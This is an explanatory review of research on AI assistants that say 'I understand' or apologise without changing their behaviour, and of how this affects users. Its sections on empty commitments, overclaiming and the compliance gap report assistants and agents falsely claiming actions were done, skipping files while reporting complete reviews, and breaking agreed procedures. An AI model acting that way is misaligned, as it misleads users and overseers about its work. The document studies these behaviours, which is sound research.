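# Psychological effects on users of AI assistants that seem to listen but do not change

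## What it means for an assistant to listen and not change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often use the phrases of a considerate listener, like "I understand", "you're right" and "I'm sorry". They don't always act accordingly, and may carry on as before. Evidence on how this affects people's frustration, trust and wellbeing comes from fields including human-computer interaction, the psychology of apology and fairness, and psychotherapy research.

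For example, a user tells an assistant that the rent is overdue, work is piling up and they can't take in much, and asks for brief answers without lists. The assistant replies that it understands completely and will keep things simple. When the user asks what to tell the landlord, the assistant gives an answer with four headings and fourteen bullet points.

The assistant's first reply is an acknowledgement, which signals that the assistant has taken in a request, correction, complaint or feeling. Uptake is the later behaviour that the user's message called for. Here that meant a few plain sentences; elsewhere it might be a corrected answer, a preference the assistant still follows a week later, or a completed action. Validation means telling someone that their feelings or reactions make sense. "Anyone would feel swamped by this" validates the user without agreeing with any of their beliefs,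 such as that the landlord is targeting them. An outsider can check for all three in a transcript or a log of the assistant's actions, without having to decide whether software understands anything.

The assistant runs on a language model, a statistical system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. It builds a reply piece by piece, each piece depending on the conversation so far. Developers then train it further towards replies that people rate highly. Habits of style can survive both stages of training. McGill University gives the em dash as an example of how a pattern that is common enough in the training text can become a fixed feature of a model's output if nobody corrects it later. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT used to keep using em dashes after users told it to stop, until a fix that OpenAI's chief executive,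 Sam Altman, announced in November 2025. The model produces the sentence "I'll keep it simple" and the fourteen bullet points by the same process of prediction, and nothing in the basic design guarantees that the bullet points will match what the sentence promises.

### Corrections, promises and sympathy

The assistant accepted a correction from the user with the overdue rent but did not follow it. Some evaluations already score this kind of failure. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, scores the handling of corrections from 1 to 5. A system gets 3 if it detects and acknowledges a correction but does not respect it afterwards, and 2 if it detects the correction without clearly acknowledging it. Read literally, the scale ranks an assistant that quietly fixes the mistake below one that says "got it" and ignores the correction. The scoring rests on the assumption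 that acknowledging a correction has value even when the assistant does not follow it, which nobody has shown.

Whether an assistant acts on a correction is easier to measure than how this affects people. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) first recorded how each of ten models answers a question when nobody specifies a format, so that a ban on bullet points would count as a correction only for a model that would have used them. To pass, a model had to obey the correction in every version of the instruction that contained it. On tasks the researchers picked for difficulty, the models' average scores across single corrections and combinations of two and three ranged from 34% to 65%. The best model, Kimi K3, passed 80% of single corrections and 50% of combinations of three. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), 30.6% of failed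 attempts got the task itself right but broke an instruction along the way. Instructions about what to say and how to format it were among those the models broke most. Neither test involved a frustrated person or compared warm with neutral wording, so neither measured the psychological effects on users.

The failure can also appear later. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) describes assistants that accept a user's correction of a bad suggestion and later make an equally bad one. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants would learn how each of four simulated users wanted to be helped, using 99 sessions per user that covered four months of simulated life. Even when the right preference was available to the model, its default behavior was hard to override. For *RecalibrateGPT* (2026), 12 real users who work with language models at least five days a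 week supplied 96 examples of corrections they keep retyping, and the fatigue they described clustered around breakdowns over several turns.

An action promised but not taken is harder for the user to spot. If an assistant with no means of running tomorrow morning writes "I'll remind you at nine", the user learns the truth at some point after nine. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment: a promise of later action that nothing in the assistant's tools or setup can carry out. They distinguish it from a false claim that the action is already done ("Reminder set") and from a promise that the assistant could keep, had it only called the right tool. They sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and the like to four small open models that had no tools. In 45.9% of replies the model made an empty promise or claimed an action that never happened.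 The figure for a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 4.4%, mainly because it usually told users plainly that it couldn't do what they asked. (GPT-6.1 Sol also served as the judge, including of its own replies.)

Stronger models have a similar problem on long tasks. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked the logs. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the omission. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, gives an especially clear example, in which an assistant agrees to read fifty files individually, then issues one batch command for all of them. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, did this in all ten sessions under the study's default wording. It never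 did so when the prompt expressly forbade batching, and four of the six models Shin tested mostly complied with that instruction. The wording of a request can therefore affect whether an assistant does what it agreed to do.

The remaining failure is offering only sympathy when the person needed practical help. Suppose someone writes that they can't afford their medication this week, and the assistant replies that this sounds frightening and that their worry makes sense. The sympathy may be apt, but the person still has no medication, and the reply hasn't mentioned a pharmacist, a cheaper equivalent or an assistance scheme. Researchers on support make a similar distinction. *From Dyads to Groups* (2026) counts validation, sympathy and encouragement as emotional support, and advice, teaching and referral (a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation) as informational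 support. In one of its experimental conditions, AI agents were instructed to give informational support and no emotional support, so the two can be separated in practice. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns who turn to chatbots, also codes emotional attunement separately from practical steps. One participant said, "Sometimes I talk to AI because it feels like they care." The participant sometimes felt cared for, but we can't tell from this remark whether they also needed something else and went without it.

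### Four possible assistants

To find out how an assistant's words of acknowledgement affect users, researchers have to separate them from its behaviour. Suppose the user with the overdue rent complains about the bullet points. The assistant could acknowledge the complaint and stop using bullet points, acknowledge it and keep using them, stop without acknowledging it, or keep using them without acknowledging it.

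| | Changes | Does not change |
|---|---|---|
| Warm wording | Apologises, then answers in three sentences | Apologises, then sends another long list |
| Neutral wording | Answers in three sentences without comment | Sends another long list without comment |

All four cases exist. *AgentHabit* (2026), a catalogue of how agents behave on everyday tasks, uses the label "neutral compliance" for an agent that revises its work after criticism without mentioning the earlier problem. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes the opposite case, a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e in a word and then insists on its answer.

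The comparison that matters most lies in the right-hand column. Let Y be some outcome for the user, scored so that higher is better, and define

D = Y(warm wording, no change) − Y(neutral wording, no change).

If D is positive, the words soothe users even though they got nothing else. If D is negative, the words make the inaction worse, perhaps because they raised a hope or because users feel mocked. If users rate their calm at 5 out of 10 after an apology and another list, and at 4 after the same list with no apology, D is +1. D would still be +1 if three plain sentences instead of the list had brought them to 9, so a positive D doesn't justify leaving the behaviour as it is.

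There is no reason to expect a single value of D. The same apology could bring relief within a minute and reduce trust by the end of the week. It may help someone who mainly wanted company but not someone who has to write to a landlord tonight, and an average near zero could hide that difference. Repetition probably matters too, since a user can learn something from a sixth "I'm so sorry, you're right" that they couldn't learn from the first.

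No experiment on language models seems to have varied wording and change independently, so estimates of D have to come from indirect evidence. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares several styles of chatbot apology, but every apology came with a resolution of the problem, so the whole study falls in the left-hand column. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) is more relevant. In its records of undergraduates' conversations, an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest positive predictor that the student would continue the conversation. But several of the apologies it quotes come with a corrected answer, so warmth and change are confounded. Continuing is also a poor measure of whether the student is better off, because a student may keep typing when the problem is still there.

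### When an assistant is right not to change

An assistant that changed whenever a user objected would be useless, and the definitions have to allow for that. The best evidence comes from *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models with scripted challenges such as "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 replies. The models validated the user in 85% of replies and kept their original claim in 65%. A third of replies contained an explicit apology, but apologizing was only weakly related to changing the claim. The models kept their claim in 59% of replies with an apology and 68% of those without.

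The researchers challenged first answers whether or not they were right. On the factual questions, about 96% of first answers were right, so holding firm was usually correct. The problem is the apology, which can leave the user believing that the assistant has reconsidered or that the original answer was mistaken.

A complaint also does not show that the user is right. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) finds that real users object more often when an assistant disagrees with them than when it endorses their view, whether the assistant's position is correct (19.3% against 7.2%) or incorrect (23.8% against 12.2%).

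Failing to change is therefore a fault only when the assistant should have changed or when it claimed to change. It should change when the user is right, when they ask for something reasonable that it can do, or when they need help that it can give. The assistant with the bullet points should have changed, and it falsely claimed to. ChatGPT should have changed its miscounted letters, but it never claimed to. A model that says "you're right, I've corrected that" and repeats a true answer is at fault only for the false claim.

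An honest refusal fails on neither count. Tang and colleagues have a separate label for replies in which the assistant declines an impossible request or tells the user how to get the result another way, and they count these as good behaviour. They count declining a request that the assistant could have met as a drawback. Warm wording can make a refusal grating without making it dishonest. *Beyond Bullshit* recounts an exchange in which a user asked DuckDuckGo's chatbot for links to its sources. The chatbot said it couldn't provide them and apologised for any inconvenience. When the user asked why, it gave reasons to do with copyright and endorsement, then repeated the apology. It had not promised any links. Whether the second apology helped or annoyed the user is a question about D.

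Some people want only to be listened to. A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) described an empathetic chatbot as one that would "just be there to kind of listen", without pressure or judgement. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users vent to AI when other support is unavailable. An attentive reply does what these people asked for, while a page of unrequested advice would ignore it. But someone in danger may ask only for a listener and still need more, so the right response depends on the person's situation as well as their request.

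Some models change their answers too readily. When a user tells such a model that London is not the capital of the United Kingdom, it apologises and offers Edinburgh. Alnasser and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while the small DeepSeek 7B did so in 40%. When a user's correction is mistaken, an assistant should look at the question again and explain its answer without giving in. An assistant can also claim to have looked again when it hasn't, and *AgentHabit* has a label for agents that say they rechecked their work but show no sign of it.

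### How the problem differs from sycophancy

Giving in over London is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The term became widely known in April 2025, when users complained that ChatGPT was sucking up to them, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) strictly defines one part of it, sycophantic agreement, as agreeing with a user's incorrect claim when the model gives the correct answer without pressure. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that flattery is separate from agreement, since a model can do either without the other.

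Identifying sycophantic agreement thus means comparing an answer with the truth, while identifying listening without changing means comparing an assistant's words with its own later behaviour. In the second case, the user's view may be correct. The person who wanted short answers, for example, made no false claim that the assistant could echo. Smyth and colleagues separate overclaiming from sycophancy on similar grounds, because their prompts expressed no opinion. Others use the word more broadly: Shin writes of "false compliance sycophancy", and Alnasser and colleagues regard yielding in tone but not in substance as a subtler variant. The broader usage is defensible because both behaviours please the user in the moment, but their remedies conflict. Training a model to keep its position when users disagree will reduce sycophantic agreement, but may well lead it to ignore more corrections.

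Validation adds to the confusion. *PARROT* (2025) notes that ELEPHANT, a well-known test of "social sycophancy", counts validation among the behaviours it measures. Telling a frightened person that their fear makes sense can therefore raise a model's sycophancy score, even if the model has not agreed to anything untrue.

The two problems can also occur in the same conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that write a user's claim into their stored notes and let it distort later answers. Taking the claim back in conversation worked less well than having the agent edit the notes. Such an agent accepts the claim too easily and then responds too little to the correction. Users in *Feedback by Design* (2026) reported similar annoyances with assistants that missed the nuance of an instruction and also agreed when the user was wrong.

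Sycophancy scores cannot substitute for D. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that their work does not evaluate how people perceive it.

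## How a language model can agree with a user and not change

When the assistant tells the user with the overdue rent that it will keep things simple, saying so does not change the model. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and in ordinary products these stay fixed while people chat. For each reply, the software gives the model the text of the conversation so far (its context), and the model continues that text. An assistant that says "I'll learn from this" is therefore normally wrong. The developer may use the conversation to train a later model, but that won't help the user with the current problem.

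A correction can affect a model's later replies in only two ways. It can stay in the context and influence every later reply in the same conversation. The product may also save it as a note, usually called "memory", and insert that note into the context of later conversations.

The model also has no memory of why it gave an earlier answer, although it will produce a reason if asked. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025) looks at how people hold a chatbot to account for a mistake, using 24 conversations from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. Some users contradicted the false claim with what they knew, and some tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer. Others proposed an explanation, such as that the chatbot had hallucinated or deceived them, and asked it to confirm this. Others just complained.

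In one conversation, a user wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop, but ChatGPT kept giving links that didn't work. The user asked for a link from Acer's Japanese site instead. ChatGPT apologised and supplied one, which was also wrong. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologised again and suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. It promised to do its best with future questions but gave no link this time.

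Erdal calls this "performative accountability". When users treat the chatbot as answerable for its conduct, it generates the kind of text an answerable person would produce. Consistent with this, Alnasser and colleagues found that the models they tested apologised more often when the challenge was stronger, in 42.4% of replies to strong challenges compared with 22.5% of replies to mild ones. We can't estimate how common such exchanges are from the WildChat conversations, because Erdal found them partly by searching for repeated apologies.

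### Instructions that fade

A correction can lose its influence as the conversation grows, even if it stays in the context. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* with 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a preference and a later question. For example, a user might mention disliking jazz, chat about other things, and then ask what to do in New Orleans, where a generic answer would include jazz clubs. After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

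The user's stated preference was still in the text the model received. On questions about restaurants at ten turns, a one-sentence reminder to consider that preference raised the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers that followed it from 7% to 91%. At 300 turns, Gemini scored 5% with the same reminder, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 98%. So some failures occurred because the model didn't apply an available preference unless reminded, and others because it lost track of the preference in a very long text.

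Zhao and colleagues also counted "inconsistency violations", in which a reply correctly acknowledges the user's preference and then recommends something that contradicts it. Without help, the models mostly gave generic answers that ignored the preference. Reminders made them follow it more often, but when the researchers added reminders and similar aids, some of the remaining failures were inconsistency violations. D measures whether users mind these more than generic answers, but no users took part in this study.

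Those models are old. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, used instructions about style and format from real conversations and ran each simulated conversation for 50 turns. Ten of the eleven models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. When the user gave one instruction at the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. When the user added instructions one at a time, up to three, accuracy fell by an average of 63%, and Gemini's fell by 40%.

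Replacing an old instruction with a new one brought accuracy back to about its starting level, but accuracy then often dropped faster than before. A user would see the assistant follow each instruction at first and then drift from it, and could easily believe that the next reminder would have a lasting effect.

### Early answers that persist

The assistant's own earlier replies are also part of the context, and they can make a correction less effective. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks they do well when given the full instructions at once, but had a simulated user reveal the instructions piece by piece. For example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt.

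Average performance fell by 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. Splitting the task into pieces accounted for little of the drop, since models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues traced much of the loss to models that answered too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then built on their own wrong answers. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did no better than the rest.

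*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested part of this explanation by deleting the model's past replies from the context and keeping the user's messages. Performance on the piecemeal maths problems then partly recovered. The paper found that earlier replies often distracted or confused the models that had written them.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe the same problem in terms of probability. Suppose a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", which could mean a board meeting or an engineering postmortem (a discussion of why something failed). Write z for the possible meaning, D for the conversation so far and c for a later clarification. Bayes' rule gives

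p(z | D, c) ∝ p(c | z, D) × p(z | D).

If the two meanings start at 50% each, and the clarification is 99 times as likely if the user meant "postmortem" as if they meant "board meeting", then "postmortem" should end at 99%. But if the assistant has already written a board memo and behaves as though "board meeting" were certain, "postmortem" starts at zero and stays there, because 99 times zero is zero. The formula describes how the assistant behaves, and Lin and colleagues did not measure any such probability inside the model.

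In practice the assistant accepts the clarification and adds a paragraph on root causes, but keeps the polished tone of a board memo. Lin and colleagues call these leftovers from the earlier interpretation contamination. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on writing, planning and coding. Pro succeeded on 42.8% of tasks when the ambiguous request came first and 50.0% when the clarification came first. For Flash, the rates were 45.7% and 55.4%. Contamination was about twice as high in coding as in writing, probably because an early assumption about a program affects everything that depends on it. The researchers acknowledge that the order of information could have mattered for other reasons, but contamination also fell when they explicitly cancelled the earlier interpretation.

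Newer models handle simple corrections much better. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, simulated users who added details, revised them and switched to related tasks. After six changes, GPT 5.5 dropped from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths problems and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. When the user only revised two details, it still scored 97.0% on the maths. Its score fell further, to 87.5%, when the user switched tasks twice and it had to drop one task, keep the parts that still applied and carry on with another. A user who changes "New York" to "Brooklyn" can therefore expect a recent model to follow the correction, at least on tasks like these.

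A model can also make a correction and lose it later in the conversation. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight turns of changing requirements. It found that in 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

### When the feedback is nearly perfect

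Users' corrections are often vague or mistaken, so a failure to follow them isn't always the model's fault. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) largely ruled out this explanation by testing models with well-informed feedback. When one model, the solver, failed a problem, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer and, for some tasks, a complete worked solution. It then explained the solver's mistake without revealing the answer. The solver tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and the nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition maths.

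With good feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a maths contest, and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It scored 26.7 and 10.6 points lower when the feedback was only that the answer was wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and the solvers then levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. Even the best remained 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Claude was nearly perfect at multiplying five-digit numbers, but no solver passed 20% when the multiplication followed the rules of base 16.

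Jiang and colleagues then sorted the problems that Claude had still not solved. Another model, o4-mini, did the sorting, and agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. On the four tasks they report, the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback accounted for 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors, and faulty feedback for at most 30.8%. (The 100% figures include AIME, which has only 30 problems, so they cover few cases.)

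The researchers tested several possible causes and ruled most of them out. Solvers that were more confident in their first answer were no less likely to improve. Familiarity with a topic, estimated from Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference, and neither did the number of reasoning steps a problem needed. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the failures. Making the output more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the solver had already tried worked better, but still fell short of the target. On multiple-choice questions, solvers often returned to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong, even though ruling out wrong options would have led them to the right answer.

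"Resistance" is a slightly misleading word for these failures. A solver that can't do arithmetic in base 16 may follow a hint as far as it is able and still fail. Sometimes the solver's original answer is also defensible. In one example, Llama 4 Scout answered that the Green Revolution began with wheat, received feedback hinting at another crop, and answered wheat again. Histories of the period often do begin with Norman Borlaug's wheat.

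*Feedback Friction* measures how well models take up feedback, not how users feel. The feedback came from a model, and no user read the replies. The paper shows that a model can have a clear, accurate correction in its context and still not reach a correct answer. The scores ignored whether the model being corrected had accepted the criticism in words, so they don't show how often such failures come with "you're right."

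### What ratings reward

The assistant probably sounds so agreeable while it fails partly because of how developers use human ratings. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the complaint about bullet points. One reads "You're absolutely right, I'm sorry, I'll keep it short from now on", and the other just promises shorter answers. The rater may well prefer the apology. If the comparison covers only a single reply, the rater never sees the later turns that would show whether the assistant keeps its promise. Training on many such choices can make the assistant more likely to agree and apologise without making it more likely to do what it promised.

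Shin states as a theorem that if training rewards text and never observes actions, there will inevitably be a gap between what a model agrees to do and what it does. That condition doesn't hold for all training, because developers also reward models for results that software can check, such as code that passes its tests.

Shin's experiments offer some support. Nine people who read only the agents' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the procedure, and raters can hardly reward a difference they can't see. The models also followed instructions 97% of the time when the task was to keep an audit trail, where the explanation is part of the product, but at most 4% of the time when they had to read files individually or mask private details. But removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0% to 75%, so the available tools matter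 too. Shin varied the position of the instruction, the available tools and their accuracy, none of which isolates the effect of ratings. A more direct test would compare the same model before and after training on ratings.

Developers who judge a model by how long people keep using it could create a similar incentive. Students tend to keep talking to ChatGPT after it apologises. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) also found this, and found that ChatGPT's statements about its limits predicted less engagement. These are correlations, and a student who learns that the chatbot can't do something has good reason to leave. But a developer who trained a model for engagement would reward apologies more than honest statements about its limits.

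### What better memory and stronger models would fix

Some causes of these failures are probably confined to older models, or better memory and greater ability will fix them.

Memory can make up for fixed weights. If the product saves "prefers short answers, no lists" and loads it into every conversation, then "I'll remember that" is true, and the user needn't repeat it. This also helps keep the preference from fading, since the software can include the note each time. But the model has to judge when the note applies, and current models are poor at this. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's preference as a saved memory. Each model answered the same request in two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where it should not. Depending on the model, it used the preference both times in 71–92%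 of pairs and answered suitably both times in only 3.6–18.3%.

In one pair of situations, a user with a saved preference for single-origin, hand-poured coffee wants a drink suggestion at a market counter. In the second situation, the user has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it could pick from four ready-made replies, but when it wrote its own, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. A coffee purist might agree with that advice, so this case is debatable, but the pattern is general. Even where a model had picked suitable ready-made replies for both situations, the answers it wrote itself used the preference both times in 72–92% of pairs. Users of the 2025 models had to worry that the assistant would forget what they had told it, but users now may find that it sticks to an old preference even after they describe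 circumstances that call for something else.

Saved preferences also go out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulated months of conversation in which life events changed what a user wanted. All 25 frontier models tested sometimes followed an outdated preference, even when the user had expressed the current one within the previous two weeks.

Memory helps even less with early commitment, because the correction is already in the context. Tack and colleagues simulated perfect memory by correctly restating the user's full current request at every turn. On database questions that involved task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, two-thirds of the way to the 80% it scored when given the same questions in a single message. Starting the answer afresh from the corrected request, or asking about an ambiguity before answering, addresses the cause more directly. In a small test by Lin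 and colleagues, settling the ambiguity before answering eliminated contamination.

Greater ability should remove failures where the model understood the feedback but couldn't solve the problem, and it already seems to have removed most of the trouble with simple revisions. Losing performance over several turns is not inevitable either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer. The lookups did not generally prevent the loss, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance.

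Neither improvement changes which replies get high ratings. A stronger model trained on the same single-reply comparisons would still be rewarded for a well-phrased apology, and might phrase it better. Developers would instead have to reward what the model does after the acknowledgement. Zhao and colleagues showed that training of this kind can work. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on conversations in which up to ten unrelated turns separated a preference from the question it applied to. On topics it had not seen in training, the model followed preferences better than any prompting or retrieval method they had tried, and the benefit extended to conversations with 70 turns in between.

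## Why people can feel heard when nothing changes

The raters who prefer a warm apology to a plain one may be responding to something that does help people. Someone whose mother has just died doesn't expect a chatbot to fix anything, but may still be glad of a reply that shows understanding. If being understood is valuable in itself, an assistant that offers only words has still given the user something of value.

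Feeling heard is a person's sense that another has understood them and cares about what they said. According to *Feeling heard* (2023), a review that covered several fields, researchers had not yet treated it as a concept of its own. Those who study couples and families use a similar concept, perceived responsiveness, which is the belief that people close to us understand and value our needs and goals, and support us in fulfilling them. The questionnaire in *Perceived Partner Responsiveness Forecasts Behavioral Intimacy as Measured by Affectionate Touch* covers understanding, validation and caring, with items such as "My partner understands me". Some items are also about what the partner does. One in *Adult attachment and relationship satisfaction among young adults* (2026) reads "My partner responds to my needs in a timely way", so a partner who said the right things but never acted would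 score lower on it.

Feeling heard and perceived responsiveness are both different from having a problem solved. A friend can listen well to the user with the overdue rent but have no money to lend, while a clerk at the letting agency can grant an extra week while paying the user little attention. Feeling heard still matters. People who find their partner less responsive than they would like tend to be in a worse mood and less satisfied with the relationship, according to *Spillover Effects When Taking Turns in Dyadic Coping*. But partners have a history of doing things for each other, so this finding may not apply to software.

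Even a simple program can give people some sense of being heard. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords, then turned the user's own words into a question or added a stock phrase. When a woman typed that she was depressed much of the time, ELIZA replied that it was sorry to hear she was depressed. Weizenbaum wrote that it was hard to convince some people that the program wasn't human. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. We can't tell from these anecdotes whether anyone felt better afterwards.

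### An apology for a broken game

In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) ran an early experiment that comes close to measuring D. The researchers told 70 people, most of them students, that they would be testing a new web game and could win $100. Everyone played for five minutes. For half of the players, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on, as if the internet connection were slow. The nine freezes lasted 81 seconds in total, and most came in the second half of the game. These players rated their frustration after the game at 4.8 out of 10, compared with 3.6 for the others, so the freezes raised frustration, but only moderately.

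The computer then gave each player one of three questionnaires, all similar in length and chattiness. One did not ask about feelings, and its closed questions gave players no way to mention the freezes. Another let players vent by asking about delays and frustration and inviting them to describe their reaction, but it did not respond to what they wrote. These players had what fairness researchers call "voice," a chance to state one's view.

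The supportive version asked mostly the same questions as the venting version, but it also replied when players rated their frustration. If a player reported being very frustrated, the program said it sounded as though they had felt really frustrated and asked, "Is that about right?" If the player said no, it apologised and let them correct the description. It then said "That must feel lousy" and apologised for the computer's part in the experience.

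Everyone then played again without freezes. They had to play for three minutes and could continue for up to 20. Klein and colleagues had deliberately made the game dull and offered no reward for continuing, and they expected people who were still annoyed to quit sooner. Among players who had experienced the freezes, those who got the supportive questionnaire played for about 16 minutes on average, compared with just under 12 for those whose feelings the computer had ignored and 9 for those who had vented.

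With frozen and unfrozen players combined, the supportive group played significantly longer than the ignored and venting groups. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations from the ignored group and 1.2 from the venting group. Both effects are conventionally large, but with about 23 people in each group, the true sizes could be quite different. The ignored and venting groups did not differ significantly. Letting people complain therefore had no detectable benefit by itself, and the computer's reply to the complaint seems to be what led people to play longer.

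Klein and colleagues concluded that the reply relieved people's frustration. That is reasonable, but it assumes that people played longer because they felt relieved. Players' own ratings of their frustration and satisfaction did not differ reliably between the three questionnaires. The supportive reply also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen. They may have needed some relief too, since nearly everyone found the game a bit frustrating. But the friendly words may instead have made people like the computer more, or made them more willing to keep playing to please it.

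The experiment resembles a test of D because the computer apologized without giving players back their lost 81 seconds or promising to stop the freezes. But Klein and colleagues measured the effects of warm and neutral wording only after the freezes had stopped for everyone. To estimate D, they would have needed a second game that froze as badly as the first, and in that game an apology might have made people quit sooner. The program also showed a little uptake, since it revised its description of the player's feelings when the player corrected it. We can't tell how much this contributed compared with the sympathy or the apology, because every supported player received all three.

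In a longer report on the work, Klein and colleagues discussed how people might misuse such a system. An obvious worry is that a company might apologize instead of repairing the product, because an apology costs much less.

### What people like about empathic AI replies

Modern chatbots write much better replies than a 1999 questionnaire could. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separately tested how recipients were affected by who wrote a message and by who they thought had written it. AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones, and the AI was also better at detecting emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they realised a message came from AI.

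When Yin and colleagues labelled the messages correctly, the two effects roughly cancelled out and people felt equally heard by AI and by humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). This is the relevant comparison for assistants, because people who open ChatGPT know they are talking to software. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) describes another experiment, in which AI wrote all the replies and the researchers labelled them at random as human or AI. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathetic.

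People often can't tell whether an AI or a person wrote a text unless it is labelled. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, showed 275 Australians two summaries of a medical consultation, one by an AI and one by a clinician. Participants strongly preferred the AI summary, including for its empathy, but did little better than chance at identifying it.

These studies show that AI has a fairly consistent advantage over people in blind ratings. Because they compare AI with people, they don't show what a warm reply adds to a neutral one. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to rate replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three language models wrote some of the replies, and 27 people with a background in psychology wrote the rest. On a five-point scale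 of empathy, the human replies averaged 3.71 and the models' averaged 4.14 to 4.20, a difference of 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations. An earlier review of 19 such comparisons found an average advantage of 0.54 standard deviations.

Gueorguieva and colleagues then divided each reply into ten kinds of "tactic", such as paraphrasing, validation, advice and questions, and searched for common sequences. A typical AI reply might open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", restate the person's situation and validate their feelings, then move to advice and information, with more reassurance mixed in. This template fitted 83–90% of the AI replies and 40% of the human ones. In a second set, it fitted 60–83% of 2,962 replies from three somewhat newer models, but only 6% of the popular Reddit comments used as the human comparison. The Reddit commenters often talked about their own similar experiences. In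 the first set, each model asked a question in between 1% and 11% of its replies.

It is unclear how much validation contributed to these high ratings. Yin and colleagues also had outside raters assess their messages, and found that the AI concentrated on emotional support and avoided excessive practical suggestions, which may do less to make people feel heard. But holding back advice can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first set gave advice in 89–99% of their replies, about as often as the human writers or more often, and people still preferred them. Nearly every reply combined validation with some kind of help, so we can't tell from the ratings how well people would have liked validation alone.

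A virtual reality experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each talk four times to an animated counsellor that ran on GPT-4o mini. In every conversation, the counsellor asked two moderately personal questions and followed up on the answers. Two conversations used "attuned" wording, in which the counsellor validated what people told it and picked up on the details. The other two used neutral, professional wording. The researchers also varied whether the counsellor copied the person's posture and facial expressions.

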